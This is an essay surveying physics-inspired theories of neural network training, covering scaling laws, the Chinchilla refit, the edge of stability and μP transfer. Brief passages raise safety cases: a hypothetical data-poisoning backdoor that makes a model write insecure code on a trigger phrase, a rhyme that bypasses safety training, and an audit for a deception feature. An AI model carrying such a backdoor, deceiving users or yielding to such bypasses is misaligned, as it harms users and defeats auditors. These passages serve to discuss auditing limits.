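Physicists had theories of learning in simple networks long before anyone built a language model. In 1982 John Hopfield described a network of units that are each on or off, with a weight on the connection between every pair. He defined an energy that depends on the weights and on which units are on, and let each unit switch whenever switching lowers the energy. With suitable weights, a stored picture sits at a low point of the energy, so a network that starts from a damaged copy settles into the original. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used methods from the study of disordered magnets to calculate that N units can hold about 0.14N random pictures, beyond which recall fails abruptly. Elizabeth Gardner calculated in 1988 how many random examples a single unit with N inputs can learn by any training method.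 She showed that the fraction of all weight settings that get every example right shrinks to zero at 2N examples. Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, whose Boltzmann machine added random switching to Hopfield's network.

Gardner's result concerns typical examples. A unit with 1,000 inputs can almost certainly learn 1,800 random examples, but four deliberately chosen ones can be impossible for it to learn.

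Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace current work back to these models and match terms from statistical physics with terms from deep learning. The loss corresponds to energy, and the randomness from using a new sample of data at each step corresponds to temperature. They warn that the match is loose. This randomness is stronger in some directions than in others, so training may not settle into equilibrium. The gas laws hold only at equilibrium, so a theory of networks can't assume that a few state variables are enough to describe them.

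### Scaling laws as gas laws

The comparison with thermodynamics became popular after *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and found that the loss falls as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the compute (the total arithmetic done in training). Many details of the network's design hardly mattered. They wrote that one might see these relations as "analogues of the ideal gas law", which holds regardless of most details of a gas's molecules.

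"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" gave some grounds for comparing its formulas to the ideal gas law. Combining its fitted formulas gave a predicted exponent of 0.054 for the fall of loss with compute, and the measured exponent was 0.050. Carnot had used the gas laws in the same way, to get from one measured relation to another. But the constant k in pV = NkT is the same for every gas, whereas the constants in the paper's formulas change with arbitrary choices such as how text is split into tokens. The paper also left open which results would hold for data other than language. The formulas looked more like the equation of state of one particular substance, which has to be found by measurement.

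Kaplan and colleagues hoped someone would find the "statistical mechanics" beneath this "thermodynamics". They also warned that a smooth fall in the loss may hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, much as steady economic growth does not reveal the inventions behind it.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that the underlying theory is starting to appear. Jamie Simon works partly at Imbue, an AI company whose chief executive, Kanjun Qiu, called the claim "a little bit controversial in the field" in Imbue's *learning mechanics*, an interview with Simon and his co-author Daniel Kunin. Simon and colleagues chose the word "mechanics" because training resembles motion. A model moves through the space of possible weights, pushed by gradients as an object is pushed by forces, and comes to rest at a low point of the loss. They offer five bodies of work as evidence for their claim.

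Some networks are simple enough to solve exactly. Take a network with two weights in a row, f(x) = abx, that must learn to multiply its input by s. For an input of 1, let the loss be ½(s − ab)². If the two weights start equal and the steps are very small, the product u = ab changes at the rate

du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is close to zero it hardly moves, because its rate of change is proportional to u. It then climbs quickly and levels off at s. Starting from u = 0.001, it reaches half its final value at a time of about 1.9 if s is 2, and about 6.2 if s is 0.5. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, for suitable data and starting weights, the training of a larger network without nonlinear operations reduces to many separate equations of this kind. The network learns the strongest relationships in the data first, and learns each one quickly after a long period of little change, although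 nothing in the training procedure changes abruptly. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complicated ones, but nobody can solve their equations in general.

Other results come from letting a network become infinitely wide, just as physicists derive the gas law for infinitely many molecules and apply it to a litre of air. Theorists found that wide networks can learn in two different ways, depending on how the designer scales the output. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 30, the loss fell but the weights barely moved, which theorists call lazy learning. When it was multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three-unit network, which is called rich learning. A falling loss therefore does not show that a network has learned features,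 so a theory has to track at least one more quantity.

Researchers found some regularities through measurement alone. Besides the scaling laws, the best known concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. Under plain gradient descent, sharpness tends to rise to a level set by the learning rate and stay there. In a blog post announcing the paper, Imbue called such findings "the gas laws of deep learning". Simon and colleagues admit that most aggregate statistics obey no simple law, or appear not to until someone plots them against the right quantity.

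Theorists have also worked out how some hyperparameters should change as a network grows. Simon and colleagues compare this with the Reynolds number. An engineer can calculate that number from a pipe's diameter and the fluid's speed, density and viscosity, and use it to predict whether the flow will be turbulent without calculating the flow itself. Similarly, a scheme called μP (maximal update parameterisation) lets developers tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one.

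The last body of work concerns networks that become alike despite different designs. Two image generators with different arrangements of layers produce nearly identical pictures when given the same random noise. The internal representations of language models also become more like those of image models as the language models improve, although Simon and colleagues cite work from 2026 showing that this result depends heavily on how one measures similarity.

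All this is stronger evidence that regularities exist than that a single theory explains them. Of the two main kinds of solvable network, one is linear in the data and the other in the weights, while real networks are linear in neither. Researchers have solved a few networks that are nonlinear in both, but Simon and colleagues concede that no common framework has come out of them.

### What the theory should be like

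Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. A comprehensive theory would cover training, internal representations and final weights together, but not in full detail, since a theory that described everything would be as complex as the networks themselves. To be useful, it should reduce trial and error over hyperparameters, help people design datasets and give AI safety work rigorous foundations. To be humble, it should have known limits, and they expect it to fail for many networks that are small, hand-built or otherwise unusual.

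Simon and colleagues want the theory to be fundamental, which is more than nineteenth-century thermodynamics achieved. They accept interim assumptions about weights and performance, but they want researchers eventually to derive these from the rule that updates the weights. This would be what Einstein called a constructive theory, closer to Maxwell's account of molecules than to Carnot's account of engines. Carnot could ignore the parts because he had a principle that every engine must obey. Simon and colleagues offer no comparable principle for networks, and they plan to start from the parts, which anyone can observe, and work up to the aggregates.

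They prefer average-case predictions because the guarantees of classical learning theory, which have to hold for every possible kind of data, are far too pessimistic for modern networks. Researchers showed in 2016 that ordinary networks can fit randomly labelled images. With ten possible labels, such a network misclassifies about 90% of new images. A guarantee based only on a network's size and its success on the training data has to cover this case too, so it cannot put the error below about 90%, even for a network trained on correct labels that is wrong only 5% of the time. A theory of typical behaviour on realistic data could in principle predict the 5%, but it would no longer cover every case.

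Simon and colleagues have scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting such a theory. Steam engines led to thermodynamics, and aeroplanes led to a theory of flight that also explained birds, so they suggest that a theory of artificial networks might shed light on brains. It would also help developers get better models from the same budget. They expect that governments will need to regulate AI in some form, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can describe clearly. A theory could identify the variables that matter, but they do not name any in this argument, and the only route to safety they describe in detail is through mechanistic interpretability.

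### What it could offer interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability relies on assumptions that nobody has derived from how networks learn. Simon and colleagues pick out four:

- Features correspond to directions in the space of activations.
- Each feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network.
- Each one matters for only a small fraction of inputs.
- Complicated computations consist of simpler ones that fit together.

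Suppose an auditor searches a model for a direction that corresponds to deceiving the user and finds none. If features are always directions, this is evidence that the model has no such feature, but if some features take another form, the search may have missed it. With a theory that derived from the training process that features are always directions, or showed when they are not, the auditor would know how strong the evidence is. I think this is the strongest safety argument for learning mechanics, but it is only a hope so far, because the formal definition of a feature is on Simon and colleagues' list of ten open problems.

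Learning mechanics might also explain how features and circuits form. Simon and colleagues compare this to the way an animal's evolutionary history explains its anatomy. Interpretability researchers, in turn, find phenomena for theorists to explain. For example, they found that small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, represent the numbers as waves, and theorists have since studied why.

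Simon and colleagues do not expect the theory to explain what a feature means. They argue that meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically, and suggest that doubters try writing a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels. People train networks for such tasks because nobody can write the formula. A theory of aggregate quantities might predict how quickly a network learns to tell dogs from cats and how often it will be wrong, but someone would still have to look inside the network or run further tests to find out whether it relies on the animals or on the background.

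### Starting from phenomena

Ziming Liu calls his version of the proposal the physics of AI. In *What's the difference* he asks researchers to record faithfully what networks do, at several levels, before trying to explain it. Physicists had to start with what people can see and then build microscopes and telescopes, whereas anyone who trains a network can observe both single neurons and the whole system from the start. Liu therefore considers the physics of AI technically easier than physics, and blames its difficulties mainly on publication culture. He distinguishes it from interpretability, which some people dismiss as storytelling and which has no agreed standard for when an explanation is complete.

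Liu works mostly with very small models, and critics doubt that his findings apply to large ones. He replies that as models get larger, a phenomenon may grow, shrink, or turn into a different phenomenon with the same cause. He is betting that many will grow or change form, and says he would side more firmly with the critics if they all shrank. He does not explain how to tell in advance which will happen.

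The August 2025 essay that gave ducks as an example of a feature makes a broader case for physics. Its author credits the biological approach with practical results, such as finding bugs and steering a model by adjusting its features, but complains that it adds complexity. The extra networks that researchers attach to a model produce millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. The author would rather find universal patterns, and dreams of a second law of thermodynamics for language models.

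One reader objected that if a one-sentence rhyme can bypass a model's safety training, a quantity averaged over millions of weights will miss the failure that matters. The author answered that "second law" was only an illustration of a guiding principle, which need not be very precise or practical. But the second law of thermodynamics was precise and practical, as James Thomson's prediction about ice showed, and a vaguer principle would lack what makes thermodynamics an encouraging precedent.

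*Is AI Physical?* favours using physics but gives further reasons for caution. Theoretical physicists tend to overvalue simplicity, and their assumptions may not hold for messy web data and undisclosed engineering details. Their shortcuts may also work in physics only because well-tested theories already support them.

### Few uses, and none in auditing

Simon and colleagues anticipate the objection that competent people have looked for a theory for decades and would have found one by now. They reply that large networks are recent, that some regularities appeared only as models grew, and that other sciences took decades too. They also anticipate the objection that theorists understand only toy networks, and reply that partial theories already help with choosing hyperparameters, designing optimisers (the procedures that update the weights) and tracing a model's outputs back to its training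 data.

*Quick paper review* finds these examples unpersuasive and argues that the paper makes a better case that some theory will exist than that it will be broad or useful. It says that most of the research so far has explained things people already knew. μP is the main exception, and even there engineers could have found the rules by experiment or with a very simple model. It adds that, according to deep learning engineers, academic theories of this kind have not been useful for large language models. Imbue's post, by contrast, says μP is used in production-scale training. Neither documents its claim, and both could be right if engineers use the rule but could manage without the theory. The criticism about novelty is harder to answer. William Thomson's experiment on ice was impressive because nobody had seen the effect before his brother predicted it, and learning mechanics has few successes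 of that kind.

The reviewer's other main criticism is that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms in any particular network, let alone a rigorous tool for auditing one. Suppose two developers train identical models on a billion documents, and one of them slips in a thousand documents that teach the model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Only one document in a million differs, so the two models would have almost the same loss, and a scaling law would make the same prediction for both. Simon and colleagues do not dispute this and leave such questions to interpretability and behavioural tests, so the objection holds against anyone who hopes learning mechanics could replace either.

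A reader of the review compared networks with physical materials. Almost any dilute collection of molecules behaves like a gas, but a metal's fatigue and fracture strength can depend on the details of the particular sample. The reader thought that in networks the difference would be one of degree, because there are many more settings to vary. Nobody has yet worked out where most of the properties that matter for safety would fall between these two cases.

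### Whether the missing theory is one of data

The same reader drew a different lesson from the shortage of applications, that the complexity theorists are missing is probably in the data. They have built an impressive account of the learning process but still can't say much about the best language models. The argument draws on the no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose a learner has seen some labelled images and must label a new one as a cat or a dog. Of all the logically possible labellings that fit the images it has seen, half call the new one a cat, so on average every learning method is right half the time. A method can do better only if the world has some structure and the method suits that structure. We can see that writing Ruby code is closer to writing Python code than to designing a jet turbine, but no theory lets us calculate this in advance.

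The reviewer answered that the theorems concern the learner as much as the data, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of text. They also asked why a theory of data should be more useful than the theory of learning has been. Simon and colleagues hold that both are necessary and count the theory of data as part of learning mechanics. This enlarges their programme but does not answer the objection, because they concede that no one has yet found a simple description of data.

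Scaling laws offer one test of how much the data explain. In *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted how fast the loss should fall as a model gets more text. They used only two statistics of the text: how quickly the correlation between two tokens (words or pieces of words) fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as more of the preceding text becomes available. They adjusted no free parameters, and report a close match with two styles of model trained on simple stories and on Wikipedia articles. Both collections are far smaller than the text used to train today's leading models, and the theory covers only the case in which the amount of text is the limiting factor.

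*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws through a chain of theorems. It starts from Zipf's law, which says that the most common word in a text occurs about twice as often as the second most common and three times as often as the third. It then derives a law for how fast new words appear as a text gets longer, a law for how much information one long passage carries about the next, and finally a power law for the loss. The last step needs an extra condition on how much each additional piece of data helps, and no single theorem covers every case of practical interest.

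These results partly answer the question that Kaplan and colleagues left open. At least one exponent seems to depend on the text and very little on which of two kinds of network learns from it, so the text is somewhat like the substance in the container. A theory of data can also be compatible with a science of aggregate quantities, since the rate at which correlations fade is itself an average over a whole collection of text. Because it is an average, this rate can help predict the loss but cannot show what a model learned from a particular page, or why Ruby is closer to Python than to a jet turbine.

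## How well the known macroscopic laws predict and steer training

A law of training could be useful in the ways thermodynamics was. It could predict a quantity before anyone measures it, as James Thomson predicted how much pressure lowers the melting point of ice. It could help engineers choose settings, as Carnot's theory helped them choose the temperature of steam. And a theory of the parts could explain the law, as Maxwell and Boltzmann explained the gas laws by the motion of molecules. Researchers have studied three regularities closely enough to judge them on prediction, control and explanation: scaling laws, the edge of stability, and the transfer of hyperparameters from small networks to large ones.

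### Choosing a model size for a fixed budget

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means that p was typically about e⁻², or 14%. The usual formula for the loss at the end of training is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to measurements. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can always guess the next word. A/N^a is the penalty for having too few weights, and B/D^b is the penalty for too little training.

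The earlier formulas in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had no constant term E. Kaplan and colleagues found that when only the number of weights N limited the loss, it fell as N^−0.076. Doubling the weights therefore cut the loss by about 5%. When only the amount of training text limited the loss, the exponent was −0.095. They concluded that most additional compute should go to a bigger model. With ten times the compute, the best model would have about five times the weights but train on less than twice the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

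Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion after training more than 400 models. In one experiment, they trained models of several sizes at each of nine levels of compute. Models that were too small could not make full use of the text, and models that were too large reached the compute limit before they had seen enough of it. The best sizes in between implied that weights and tokens should grow in equal proportion. For Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, this meant a model a quarter of the size, trained on over four times as much text. They trained this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

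Hoffmann and colleagues blamed part of the disagreement on the learning rate, which developers usually reduce towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every model and read off the loss partway through, before the learning rate had come down, so training on less text looked less effective than it was. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes two later attempts to explain the disagreement. One group attributed it to the compute used by the last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training and the tuning of the optimiser at each size. The other traced much of it to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They had left out the embedding weights, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because the laws looked cleaner without them. Parameter count acts as a state variable in these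 laws, but unlike the volume of a gas it can be defined in more than one way, and the choice of definition was apparently enough to change the advice.

The Chinchilla paper also contained an error. It estimated the best split of compute in three ways, and the estimate from the formula above differed noticeably from the other two. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the measurements from the positions and colours of the dots in a published figure and refitted the formula.

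| Constant | Original fit | Corrected fit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 (0.03) |
| A | 406 | 482 (125) |
| a | 0.339 | 0.348 (0.02) |
| B | 411 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| b | 0.285 | 0.366 (0.02) |

The original fitting program averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so it stopped before finding the best constants. Hoffmann and colleagues have confirmed this. One clue was their report that the best model size grows as compute to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would have required about 600,000 training runs.

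With the corrected constants we can work out the best model for Gopher's budget. Training takes about 6ND operations, because each weight takes part in about six operations for each token. If the budget C is fixed, a 1% increase in N requires a 1% cut in D. The loss is lowest when the gain from the first exactly offsets the harm from the second, which happens when aA/N^a = bB/D^b. Solving for N gives

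N = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

Here aA is 168, bB is 763 and C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The first factor is therefore about 0.12 and the second about 6.0 × 10¹¹, so N is about 72 billion weights. Dividing C/6 by N gives 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per weight. This size and token count are very close to Chinchilla's.

The predicted loss for a model of the best size is 1.817 + 0.081 + 0.077, or about 1.974. A model with Gopher's 280 billion weights could train on only 343 billion tokens with the same compute, and its predicted loss is 1.993. The difference in loss is small, but a model of the best size would reach 1.993 with 53% of the compute, so Gopher's size wasted nearly half of it. The original, faulty constants give 40 billion weights and 2.4 trillion tokens, which wastes only about 11% of the compute by the corrected formula. Loss changes little near the best size, so a developer can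 get the constants quite wrong and lose little. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* likewise concludes that the advice holds under changes in the analysis.

Developers no longer strictly follow the rule of 20 training tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an empirical calibration and notes that developers often train far past it on purpose. Training a small model on more text costs more than training a larger model to the same loss, but the small model is cheaper to run. Developers can still use the formula to predict the loss for any N and D, then choose N and D according to which costs they count.

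### How far the curves can be trusted

Predicting the loss at much larger scales is harder than choosing a shape. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of measurements, including one from Meta's Llama 3, and fitted the five constants in the standard way, starting a search from thousands of points and keeping the best result. They then found other constants that matched the measurements at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest compute in the data. The fits disagreed by a factor of 14 to 146 about the compute needed to reach a given loss.

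Some of that spread came from the standard fitting method searching poorly, since its error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible and still disagreed by a factor of 75. The table of Chinchilla constants shows how this can happen. A low floor approached slowly (E = 1.69, b = 0.285) and a high floor approached quickly (E = 1.82, b = 0.366) give similar curves over the measured range and diverge only beyond it. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from nearly optimal fits, and give an algorithm that calculates it with a guarantee.

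Chinchilla was a long extrapolation, with a compute budget about 190 times the largest of the nine in the valley experiment. It succeeded, but a single run could show only that 70 billion weights were better than 280 billion. It could not locate the bottom of the valley, or test the predicted loss as strictly as William Thomson's measurements tested his brother's prediction of how far pressure lowers the melting point of ice. I think scaling laws are excellent for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data, good for predicting the loss a modest distance beyond the runs they were fitted to, and poor at predicting what hundreds of times more compute will achieve.

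### Where the exponents come from

Part of the disagreement between the published exponents comes from E, the floor on the loss. If we plot the loss from the corrected Chinchilla formula with unlimited text and don't subtract E, the apparent exponent for model size falls from about 0.11 at 100 million weights to 0.06 at a billion. The 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues reported lies between these values. Their pure power law had no floor, but it was a reasonable summary of the models they trained. A theory of the exponents has to specify whether it describes the whole loss or only the part above E.

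*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* compares exponents predicted by earlier formulas based on Zipf's law, about 0.2 for the amount of text and 0.25 for model size, with measured values of 0.095 and 0.076. But the formulas describe the loss above the floor, so the corrected Chinchilla values of 0.37 and 0.35 are a fairer comparison. Compared with those values, the predictions are too low instead of too high. The paper also notes that measured exponents vary so much between studies that no derivation is likely to account for all of them.

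Cagnetta and colleagues, who predicted the exponent for text from two statistics of the text itself, reasoned as follows.

1. The correlation between two tokens n places apart fades as n^−β.
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in these correlations has a size of about P^−1/2. A model can therefore learn to use only correlations stronger than that, which limits how far back it can usefully look to about n* = P^(1/2β).
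3. The uncertainty that remains about the next token, once a model can see the previous n, falls towards its floor as n^−γ.
4. Putting n* into this gives a loss above the floor that falls as P^(−γ/2β).

If β were 1, a model would need four times as much text to look twice as far back. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 for simple stories and 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. There are far too many possible passages to measure γ by counting, so they estimated it from the losses of networks they had trained. Networks of three different designs gave consistent values, which supports treating γ as a property of the text, but the measurement still depended on having a good network. The argument also assumes that a network quickly masters everything within the range n*, which they expect to fail for shallow networks and some other methods.

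Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, hold almost the opposite view. (This is Yizhou Liu of MIT, not the Ziming Liu who proposes a physics of AI.) They argue that the exponents are about one third for nearly any text, and that the data and the design change only the constants multiplying the power laws. For model size, they suppose that one part of the error is inversely proportional to the network's width and another to its depth. Doubling both width and depth then halves the error. It also multiplies the number of weights, N, by eight, because N grows as the depth times the square of the width, so the error falls as N^−1/3. For training time, they attribute the exponent to softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. As predictions become confident, softmax makes the gradients shrink, and progress slows in a regular way. Together the two exponents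 imply that, with the best split of compute, the loss above the floor falls as C^−1/6. The corrected Chinchilla constants give C^−0.178, which is close.

Liu and Gore also fit their formula to models from two other projects, Pythia and Farseer. The fits are encouraging but weak evidence, because Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at one third beforehand, and Mlodozeniec and Frei showed that many different curves can fit such data. A more direct test is to look inside the models. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the predicted growth of the raw scores in some attention heads, the components that choose which earlier tokens to draw on, but not in the layer that outputs the next token, where one might first look for it.

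Cagnetta and colleagues predict that the exponent depends on the text, whereas Liu and Gore expect it to stay the same when the text changes. Both could be right within limits, because Cagnetta and colleagues studied models with a small fixed amount of text and ample compute, while Liu and Gore consider models that see fresh text at every step but have a limited number of training steps. The shape of a loss curve cannot by itself show which theory is right, because, as *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (2026) points out, similar curves can come from too little data, too small a representation or unfinished training. Scaling laws are now roughly where the gas laws were before Maxwell, with several plausible explanations of the parts but no decisive experiment.

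### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Developers now follow the initial training on text with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The quantity of interest is then the model's score, which cannot rise for ever. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits it with an S-shaped curve,

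R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^k)

where R₀ is the starting score, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half of the improvement has happened and k sets the steepness. The fits begin only after about 1,500 hours of work by a graphics processor, because including the earliest stage makes them less stable.

Most research groups cannot afford enough compute to reach the ceiling, and measurements taken below it give little indication of where it is. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) therefore fits only a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds the same amount to the score. Models that had been trained on more text beforehand improved faster. In models with only 20 million weights, the loss before reinforcement learning also predicted the ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that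 the straight line and the S-shaped curve both fit the measured range almost perfectly. Predictions beyond that range were highly reliable for up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. This factor of two is much smaller than Chinchilla's 190.

A model can also use more compute while answering, for example by making several attempts. Suppose it makes k independent attempts at a programming problem, and a set of tests can recognise a correct one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But exams mix easy and hard problems, so p varies. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1), which is 50% after one attempt, 10% after nine and 1% after 99. This power law comes entirely from the mix of problems, so another exam could give a different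 curve. In a chart OpenAI published in 2024, the accuracy of its o1 model in a mathematics competition rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for each answer. Researchers have not yet tested any formula for this kind of compute as much as the one for training.

### Training at the edge of stability

Scaling laws concern the result of training, whereas the edge of stability concerns what happens along the way. Suppose that near a minimum, in some direction, the loss is ½sx², where x is the distance from the minimum and s is the curvature. The gradient is sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

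x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x

If the learning rate η times the curvature s is less than 1, x shrinks steadily. Between 1 and 2, x changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, each step overshoots by more than the one before. The threshold is therefore s = 2/η, which is 200 for a learning rate of 0.01. At that learning rate, 50 steps shrink x to about 0.5% of its original size if the curvature is 190, but increase it 117-fold if the curvature is 210.

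This suggests choosing a learning rate η small enough to keep the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, below 2/η. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that training does not work that way when they trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, using the whole dataset at every step. As Simon and colleagues recount, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η and then stayed at or just above it, while the loss kept falling. Halving the learning rate doubled the level at which the sharpness settled. The learning rate alone can therefore be used to predict the sharpness of a network with millions of weights.

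Training does not blow up at the threshold because the curvature itself changes from place to place. Picture a valley whose walls have curvature s(y), where y is the position along its floor. The loss is then F(y) + ½s(y)x², where F is the height of the floor and x is the distance from it. Along the valley, the gradient is

F′(y) + ½s′(y)x²

When the sharpness exceeds 2/η, x oscillates with growing amplitude. The second term then grows and pushes y towards places where the walls are less steep. Once the sharpness falls below 2/η, the oscillations die down and ordinary training raises the sharpness again. Alex Damian and colleagues developed this account for general networks in 2022.

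Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 by averaging over the oscillations. If σ² is the average of x², the average motion along the valley follows F′(y) + ½σ²s′(y), which is ordinary gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature. σ² can be calculated rather than measured, because it must be exactly large enough to hold the sharpness at 2/η. In a real network, the weights can keep moving in the many directions that lower the loss without raising the sharpness. They call the resulting smooth path the central flow. For several optimisers, it closely matched the whole course of training in realistic networks when every step used the full dataset.

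The central flow is the result in this area that comes closest to what Maxwell and Boltzmann did for gases. It is derived from the weight-update rule by discarding a fast, irregular motion, and the simpler law that results makes accurate predictions. But nobody can yet explain quantitatively why the sharpness of a realistic network rises. Developers of large models also estimate the gradient from a small batch of data at each step, which adds noise that the theory covers only in special cases.

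Sharpness is also a poor guide to the function that a network has learned. The two-weight network f(x) = abx, for example, multiplies its input by 2 whenever ab = 2, and its sharpness is then a² + b². With a = b = √2 the sharpness is 4, but with a = 10 and b = 0.2 it is about 100. Huang and Deng describe the same ambiguity in larger networks, where rescaling the weights can change the curvature at will without changing any output. This complicates the popular idea that networks in flatter regions cope better with new data. The edge of stability thus scores highest on prediction and fairly well on explanation. It is less useful for control, because a developer can set the sharpness through the learning rate but doesn't know which sharpness to want.

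### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The best learning rate for a network usually falls as the network gets wider, so developers cannot simply copy it from a small model. The last layer shows why. Its output is v₁h₁ + … + vₙhₙ, where the h's are the activations of n units and the v's are the layer's weights. The weights start out random, some positive and some negative, so the terms largely cancel and their sum grows only as √n. The changes made by training do not cancel. If the output is too low by e, gradient descent raises each weight by ηe times its activation, which raises the output by

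ηe(h₁² + … + hₙ²)

Every term in the bracket is positive, so if the activations are all about 1, the output rises by about ηen. With a learning rate η of 0.001, one step corrects the error e exactly in a network of width n = 1,000. At a width of 10,000, the same step overshoots by nine times the original error, and the next step is worse. The curvature in this direction is n, so the edge-of-stability threshold requires a learning rate below 2/n.

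The μP scheme avoids this by dividing the last layer's learning rate by the width n, starting its weights smaller, and applying similar rules to the other layers. One step then changes the activations by an amount that does not depend on the width. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote each learning rate as η₀ × n^c and asked which exponents c keep training well behaved as n grows without limit. They found that, apart from schemes that blow up or learn nothing, every choice leads to either lazy or rich learning. μP uses the exponents that give rich learning, in which the features change. A developer still has to find η₀ by trial, but can do so on a small model.

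Yang, Hu and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI tested this in 2022. In language models of different widths, the best learning rate fell with width under the standard scheme but barely changed under μP. They then tuned a model with 13 million weights and used its settings for one the size of BERT-large, a Google language model with 350 million. It outperformed the published results for BERT-large, and all the tuning used about as much compute as training BERT-large once. They also tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published version of GPT-3 at that size. That tuning used 7% as much compute as the final training run, whereas tuning the large model directly would have taken many full training runs. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from μP and how much from tuning more carefully than the earlier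 developers had.

Imbue and *Quick paper review* disagree about whether AI companies rely on μP, and the other evidence is indirect. Some of the 2022 team worked at OpenAI, which shows that the company was interested in μP but not that it adopted it. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had used a method called MetaP to set each layer's learning rate and starting weights, and that the settings transferred across width, depth, batch size and amount of text. Meta did not publish the method, but its description closely resembles μP with extensions. Meta therefore apparently found rules of this kind useful, whether it derived them from the theory or found them by experiment.

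Simon and colleagues point out that the theory describes infinitely wide networks, so it cannot by itself explain why transfer works at the widths people use. Several groups have since found that, under μP, a few statistics of the network settle down quickly as the width grows, and that these roughly determine the best settings. Others have extended the rules to depth, where each layer's contribution can be divided by the depth or by its square root. These choices produce different kinds of network, and theorists do not yet agree on which matters more. With plain gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate leaves the path of training almost unchanged. With the adaptive optimisers that language models use, the learning rate should instead grow as the square root of the batch size.

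μP earns its highest mark for control. It also has a better explanation than the scaling laws, because its exponents follow from the update rule. Its prediction is narrower, that the best learning rate will be nearly the same in a wider network. The theory cannot supply the rate itself, or how well the network will perform with it.

### Collapsed classes and conserved quantities

Other regularities describe the internal state of a trained network. In 2020 Vardan Papyan and colleagues reported a pattern they named neural collapse. Late in the training of an image classifier, the activations in the final layers bunch tightly around one point for each class. These points spread out as evenly as possible, forming a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. Theorists later showed that this arrangement minimises a common type of loss when training also slightly penalises large weights.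 Some quantities stay constant during training if the steps are very small. One is a² − b² in the two-weight network f(x) = abx. It stays constant because of a symmetry, since doubling a and halving b leaves the function the same. Energy is conserved in physics for a similar reason, because the laws of motion do not change with time. If training starts from a = 3 and b = 0 and must reach ab = 2, it will end with a at about 3.07 and b at about 0.65, and the sharpness will be about 9.8. Larger networks have many such quantities, and the noise and finite steps of real training make them drift in ways that theorists can partly predict.

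The known macroscopic laws do not describe what a network has learned. Neural collapse produces the same triangle for three classes whether they are cats, dogs and horses or three kinds of tumour. The other laws relate numbers such as the count of weights, the amount of text, the width and the learning rate to the loss, the sharpness or the size of a step. A developer who knew all these quantities for a language model could estimate how much more compute would lower its loss by 1%, but could not work out from them whether the model knew how to pick a lock. These laws also assume ordinary training, in which nobody has chosen the data to mislead the model.

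## Free energy: deriving macroscopic behaviour from microscopic structure

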